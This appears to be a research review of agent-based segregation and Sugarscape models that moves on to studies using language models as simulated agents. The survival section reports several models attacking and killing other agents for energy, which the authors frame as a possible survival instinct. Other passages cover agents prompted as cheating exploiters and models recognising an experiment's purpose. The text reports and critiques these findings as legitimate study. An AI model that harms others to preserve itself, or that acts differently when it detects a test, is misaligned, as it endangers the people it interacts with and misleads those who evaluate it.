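The best rule gives a home a utility of −m/s, where m measures the agent's habit of moving and s is the share of like neighbours. A rise in s from 10 to 20 per cent improves the utility from −10m to −5m, while a rise from 50 to 100 per cent improves it only from −2m to −m. These agents therefore strongly avoid being a tiny minority but care little whether a street is half-and-half or uniform. The mix matters less to agents that rarely move, because their m is small.

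This rule is short, but Epstein did not find it intuitive. Other searches have produced rules that hardly anyone could interpret. He reports one search, on the drinking habits of New Yorkers, in which the simplest rule fitted worst and the best-fitting rule contained three nested square roots, which nobody supposes drinkers calculate.

Gunaratne and colleagues write that Schelling's model cannot produce mixed and segregated areas together, but the two did coexist in the earlier runs where agents' demands differed. A city with both kinds of area therefore has at least two possible explanations. People may differ in tolerance, or they may all follow the same rule but differ in how often they move. Observing the same households repeatedly could help to decide between these explanations.

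According to *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (2024), the method explains a target once evolved rules generate it. Epstein counts such rules only as candidate explanations. The evolutionary search is also limited to the factors that the researcher supplies. Gunaratne and colleagues did not include landlords, prices or incomes, so their search could not have found a rule that depends on them.

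### Which collective results changed

Changing the agents affected some collective results much more than others. Random bidders achieved about as much of the possible gains from trade as people did, but their prices were about five times as scattered. The scatter disappeared when simulated traders learned from past offers. Reinforcement learners still segregated when they gained nothing from contact with the other type, but not when the rewards for contact were high. In the evolved city, agents still cared about their neighbours' colour, but a different form of that preference, combined with a habit of moving, produced a mixed board.

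The trading experiments are the cleanest comparison, because only the traders' way of choosing changed while the goods, the values and the auction stayed the same. The two segregation studies changed what the agents wanted as well as how they chose, so their mixed boards are not evidence that more intelligent agents would integrate a city. A closer test would keep Schelling's demand of one-half and reward learning agents only for meeting it, with a small penalty for each move. In the Spanish rings, people who waited for others to move often prevented complete segregation, and agents that can weigh future rewards might learn to wait too.

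## Language models as the agents

Researchers had to give the learning and evolved agents a reward or a target. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can act in a simulated society without either. The researcher describes the situation in words and asks the model for the agent's next move.

### How a language-model agent takes a turn

At each turn, the simulation program writes a prompt, sends it to the model and searches the reply for an action it can carry out. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) includes the prompt for a world based on Sugarscape. The first part is the same for every agent and explains the rules, such as how much energy each action uses and when an agent dies. The second part changes every turn and lists the agent's energy and age, the positions of nearby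 food and agents, any messages from neighbours, and the notes the agent made during its last three turns.

The model must summarise the situation, describe its thoughts and fill in a short form. On the form, it chooses one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying put or reproducing. It can also fill in optional lines to share energy, attack someone, send a message or make a new note.

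Sugarscape's rule M would have sent the agent to the fullest square in view. This prompt states no goal, so the program determines only what agents can do and what resources each action uses, and the model's reply determines the rest. Replies to identical prompts can differ, because the software that runs the model picks each word partly at random from the likely continuations. Other researchers have kept more of the original rules, some replacing only a single step.

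### One language-model agent on Schelling's board

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify one agent's neighbours as similar or different. About 320 agents live on a 20-by-20 board, and each wants at least 70 per cent of its neighbours to be like itself. The other agents compare group labels, as usual. This agent instead receives a sentence from each neighbour, "Sky is beautiful" from one group and "Fire is beautiful" from the other. Its prompt specifies that it likes only blue or only red. For each sentence, the language model must call one of two functions, which add one to the count of either similar or different neighbours. The ordinary program then uses these counts to decide whether the agent moves.

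Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on four messages in both the blue and the red role, with three attempts at each of the eight combinations of message and role.

| Model size (parameters) | Combinations correct, out of 8 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 3 | Wrong function, too few calls, or no usable reply |
| 2 billion | 5 | Wrong function, or no usable reply when there were three neighbours |
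| 4 billion | 8 | Nothing |
| 9 billion | 8 | Nothing |

The whole simulation then ran 20 times with the language-model agent and 20 times without it. In both versions the share of content agents rose from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 60 steps, and statistical tests showed no difference. The ordinary runs took about 2 seconds in total, and the runs with the language model took about two and a half hours (8,917 seconds). Each call to the model took about 7.3 seconds, so a single run would have lasted about 40 hours if all 320 agents had used it one after another.

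The matching curves are weak evidence that the model is reliable. One agent is 0.3 per cent of the population, and the estimates were precise only to within about 5 percentage points. Even if the agent had misjudged every neighbour, the two curves would probably have looked the same.

### Handing over the decision to move

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let language models make every agent's decisions in ten classic models, including Schelling's and Sugarscape. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B received the same information as the original rules and chose from the same actions. Zhang and colleagues scored each run by how closely its results matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 for an exact match. The language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. The rule-based runs averaged 0.911, below 1 because random draws make them differ from one another.

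Schelling's model gave the steadiest agreement of the ten models. But its score depends only on how many agents are content at the start and how many are content at the end. The first number is known before any agent moves, and the second is close to the whole population on any board that settles, whether the groups form a few large blocks or many small ones. Sugarscape's score is more informative because it combines the number of survivors, their average wealth and their Gini coefficient.

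Zhang and colleagues also varied what the agents on Schelling's board knew. When the model received only the neighbour counts that Schelling's rule uses, every agent was content by step 12, as under the rule. When it received a description of the neighbourhood in words, along with traits such as patience and the cost of moving, agents were slower to leave and were not all content until step 18. The board still ended up just as segregated.

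In *Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), language models also build the simulation. A researcher describes a phenomenon in ordinary language, and four language-model programs design the simulation, write the code, run it and compare the results with the trends predicted in the design. If the trends don't appear, the programs adjust the settings and try again, usually up to ten times. In their version of Schelling's model, the dissimilarity index rose from 0.29 to 0.74 and the average share of like neighbours rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

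The simulation is weak evidence about how language models choose where to live, because its agents followed Schelling's rule and moved whenever their share of like neighbours fell below a threshold. The procedure also keeps revising a simulation that fails to show the expected pattern, so a failure to segregate would have been treated as an error to fix.

### Chicago

Zhang and colleagues' most ambitious test simulates households moving among Chicago's 781 census tracts, with a language model making their decisions. It represents 2.65 million residents with 19,235 agents of 241 types, defined by race, income, family and kind of neighbourhood. At each step, DeepSeek-V3 first judges whether a household of a given type is satisfied with its tract, then compares other tracts by racial mix, cost, schools, safety, transport, social ties and closeness to jobs. One run takes about 275,000 calls to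 the model, even though households of the same type in the same tract share a call.

Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with several fixed rules. Each run lasted 15 steps and started from the 2010 census map with 15 per cent of households moved at random, which lowered the dissimilarity index between Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716.

| How households choose | Black–White dissimilarity after 15 steps |
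|---|---|
| Random reassignment | about 0.05 |
| Schelling's rule with a demand of one-half, random acceptable tract | 0.743 |
| Language model | 0.782 |
| Schelling's rule with a demand of one-half, best neighbouring tract | 0.788 |
| Separate threshold for each type of household | 0.875 |
| Utility rule, weighing the same kinds of factors | 0.839 |
| Census, 2010 | 0.835 |

On this index the utility rule came closest to the census, and the language model closed only about half of the gap. Zhang and colleagues favour the language model because it did well on three indices. Its values were 0.577 between Hispanic and White residents, compared with 0.608 in the census, and 0.435 between Asian and White residents, compared with 0.434. The utility rule and the separate thresholds both overstated segregation between Asian and White residents.

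Limits built into the simulation helped keep the language model's results near the census values. The simulation capped how many households of each race could move per step and how many a tract could take in, and a filter excluded tracts where the household's own race already exceeded a ceiling. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits on moving in a test on 218 tracts, segregation overshot the census values. The final index of 0.782 therefore reflects these limits as well as the households' choices. The fixed rules ran under the same caps on moves and arrivals, but the list of shared limits does not include the ceiling. If they ran without it, that could explain part of their overshoot.

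Zhang and colleagues gave the model each household type's ideal share of its own group and the weight it gives to each factor, both taken from nine published studies. They nonetheless write that the racial differences in preference arose without any hand-coded preference rule. When a simulated White family explains that too few White residents live nearby for its "preferred threshold", it may be restating its instructions.

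Race in the prompt drives the result. When the prompt omitted all mention of race, the index in the 218 tracts fell by 0.033, but it rose by 0.110 in the matching runs that included race. About 60 per cent of the rise remained after the tracts' other features were shuffled.

### Moving for the common good

In Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, the agents care about crowding and are not divided into groups. The 225 agents live in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's utility peaks at 1 in a half-full block and falls to 0.5 in a full one, the same curve as in one version of Grauwin and colleagues' model.

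Suppose one block holds 30 agents with a utility of 0.9 each, and another holds 20 with 0.8 each. An agent that moves from the first to the second loses 0.06, ending at 0.84. The 29 agents it leaves behind gain 0.02 each and the 20 it joins gain 0.04 each, so the others gain 1.38 in total. A selfish agent would instead move from the block of 20 to the block of 30, which is how blocks emptied in Grauwin and colleagues' model.

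Li and colleagues ran six models, each with and without a message board where agents could post anonymously and "like" one another's posts. The table gives total utility as a share of the highest possible total. An altruistic move here is one that raises total utility without benefiting the mover.

| Model | Total utility, no board | Altruistic moves, no board | Total utility, with board | Altruistic moves, with board |
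|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.3% | 0.934 | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0% | 0.857 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0% | 0.944 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 31.2% | 1.000 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 | 51.9% | 1.000 | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 53.8% | 1.000 | 63.6% |

The o1-mini agents' most popular post was a call for everyone to stay put and keep the blocks balanced. Li and colleagues call the first three models adaptive egoists and the last three altruistic optimisers. They conclude that choosing a language model for a simulation amounts to choosing a theory of how people behave.

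The percentages may rest on very few moves. Without the board, 53.8 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves were altruistic and 38.5 per cent benefited both itself and the others, which matches 7 and 5 moves out of 13. The altruism is also less spontaneous than the title suggests, because Li and colleagues told every agent to consider total utility as well as its own. Schelling's agents and the selfish movers in Grauwin and colleagues' model had no such instruction. The language models clearly differ in how they weigh total utility against their own, and this division held when Li and colleagues changed how much information the prompt gave about other agents' reasoning.

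### Survival in a Sugarscape-style world

Masumori and Ikegami asked whether language models would try to stay alive without being told to. Their agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving one step uses 2 units of energy, while staying put or sending a message uses 1. Having a child uses 150, and a food source supplies 50. An agent dies when it runs out of energy. Agents can give energy to others in view, or kill them and take theirs. Each model can choose not to attack, whereas Sugarscape's own agents attack whenever the combat rule requires it.

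When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being asked to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami took this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But reproduction was one of six available actions, so an agent that picked at random would also reproduce once it had enough energy.

In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, an agent was told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or blocked by poison, and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon.

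| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
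| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of the scarcity trials, though it was starving too. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. A model's behaviour in the scarcity trials also did not predict whether it would cross the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy half the time and always walked into the poison, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually refused to cross.

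Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a hint that the attacks without that sentence reflected a genuine survival instinct. But such an instinct should not depend much on wording, and the drop could equally mean that GPT-4o was playing whichever role the prompt suggested. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

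An agent's refusal to cross the poison is also ambiguous. It may turn back because it expects to die before delivering the treasure, or because it takes the warning as advice. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models form real goals or match patterns in their training text. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### Trading with agents who may cheat

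*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the agents in a Sugarscape with both sugar and spice. The simulation runs for 100 steps, with 100 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Half burn sugar quickly and spice slowly, and half do the reverse, so most need to trade. In the original trade rule, a formula sets the price and agents cannot cheat. Here, two agents chat, one proposes an exchange, and each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Afterwards, they update their beliefs and may adopt new rules, such as avoiding a particular partner.

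Hsing and colleagues compared two populations, both with prompts that described every agent as a self-interested exploiter. One used Qwen3-14B unchanged. The other used the same model after further training on a different game, in which teams decide whether to cooperate with a rival team. The training examples came from a larger model arguing for cooperation.

| | Unchanged model | Trained model |
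|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of hunger | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

Epstein and Axtell compared societies with and without trade. In this study, both populations could trade, and survival depended on whether partners kept their promises. The trained agents traded fairly but still described themselves as selfish. On a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism), they initially rated themselves −0.8, and their ratings rose by only 0.046 on average.

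The paper's main claim is that one trained agent can spread cooperation to untrained ones through conversation. The evidence comes from the team game, where a single trained member raised an untrained team's cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. In the Sugarscape comparison, all 100 agents were trained, so the result shows that cooperative habits carry over to a new setting, but not whether they spread there.

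### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Language models' training text includes many accounts of Schelling's result and of Sugarscape. A model that recognises the set-up may produce the famous pattern because the pattern was in its training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that emergent behaviour in such simulations could be "the model reflecting its training data back at us". They were criticising a study in which language models had converged on shared conventions, and they consider the problem fundamental unless researchers control the training data. They compare this to economics students, who are more likely than others to reach the textbook equilibrium in coordination games.

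The criticised researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They accept that contamination may spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out real collective dynamics. Their populations of agents had also developed a collective bias, and a large enough minority could overturn an established convention. They attribute both results to interaction between the agents.

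Researchers can measure how often models recognise an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit updated in September 2026, covers 576 language-model simulations of social behaviour. Six recent models were given the instructions from each study and correctly inferred the study's purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier check, older models did so in 50.8 per cent of cases. The audit attributes the increase to more capable models, though the earlier check covered only 39 papers.

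Recognition varied widely by topic. For most studies of strategic games, at least half of the six models recognised the study's purpose. Fewer than half did so for each study of crowd movement and spatial distribution that the audit could score. The audit gives Masumori and Ikegami's experiment as an example of a set-up so famous that models can easily infer it.

A language-model agent that recognises Schelling's experiment still cannot arrange the board to produce the expected result, because it chooses only its own next square. Recall can still affect the outcome by supplying the agent's preference. If the prompt says that the agent wants at least half its neighbours to be of its own group, the model only has to apply that preference, and segregation follows as it would from the fixed rule. If the prompt leaves the preference open, the model must get it from its training text, where agents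 in Schelling's model leave when they are outnumbered.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the models were simply recalling known results. If DeepSeek-V3 had been recreating the known map of Chicago from memory, the prompt without race should also have moved the city towards that map, but segregation fell instead. The crowding game differs so much from Schelling's set-up that his result is no guide to how to play it, and six models behaved in very different ways even though all were presumably trained on text about him. Still, neither study rules out that the models learned from text how people of a given race or income tend to choose homes.

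A sharper test would use a version of the model in which Schelling's segregation does not appear. In many of the versions that Boke and colleagues compared, the board stays mixed when demands are very high. Agents that follow their instructions would leave such a board mixed, while agents that rely on Schelling's well-known result might segregate it. Blando and colleagues' sentences about sky and fire would help disguise the test, although in their own simulation the program still applied Schelling's rule.

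### Wording and sameness

The audit also found that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome, for example by telling agents to show confirmation bias. When its researchers re-ran five well-known experiments without such flaws, the reported patterns often disappeared or reversed.

Masumori and Ikegami's agents gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of food as when it drew a map in text characters. Format doesn't affect agents in the original Sugarscape, because a program looks up the squares for them. A rational agent would choose the same square from either description, so the difference measures how well a model handles the format and is little evidence of its preferences.

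Agents that run on the same language model may also be too alike. Li and colleagues describe a tendency towards an "average persona", in which simulated people vary less than real ones because training favours mainstream patterns. Schelling's agents are just as uniform within each group, which suits a model meant to show what a mild preference can do. Uniformity matters more in a simulation meant to represent real residents, since differences in tolerance can change the pattern of segregation.

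The usual remedy is to give each agent its own profile, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 241 types of household. But when Hsing and colleagues gave two populations the same exploiter profile, one completed about four times as many trades as the other, which suggests that a model's training can outweigh the character assigned by its prompt.
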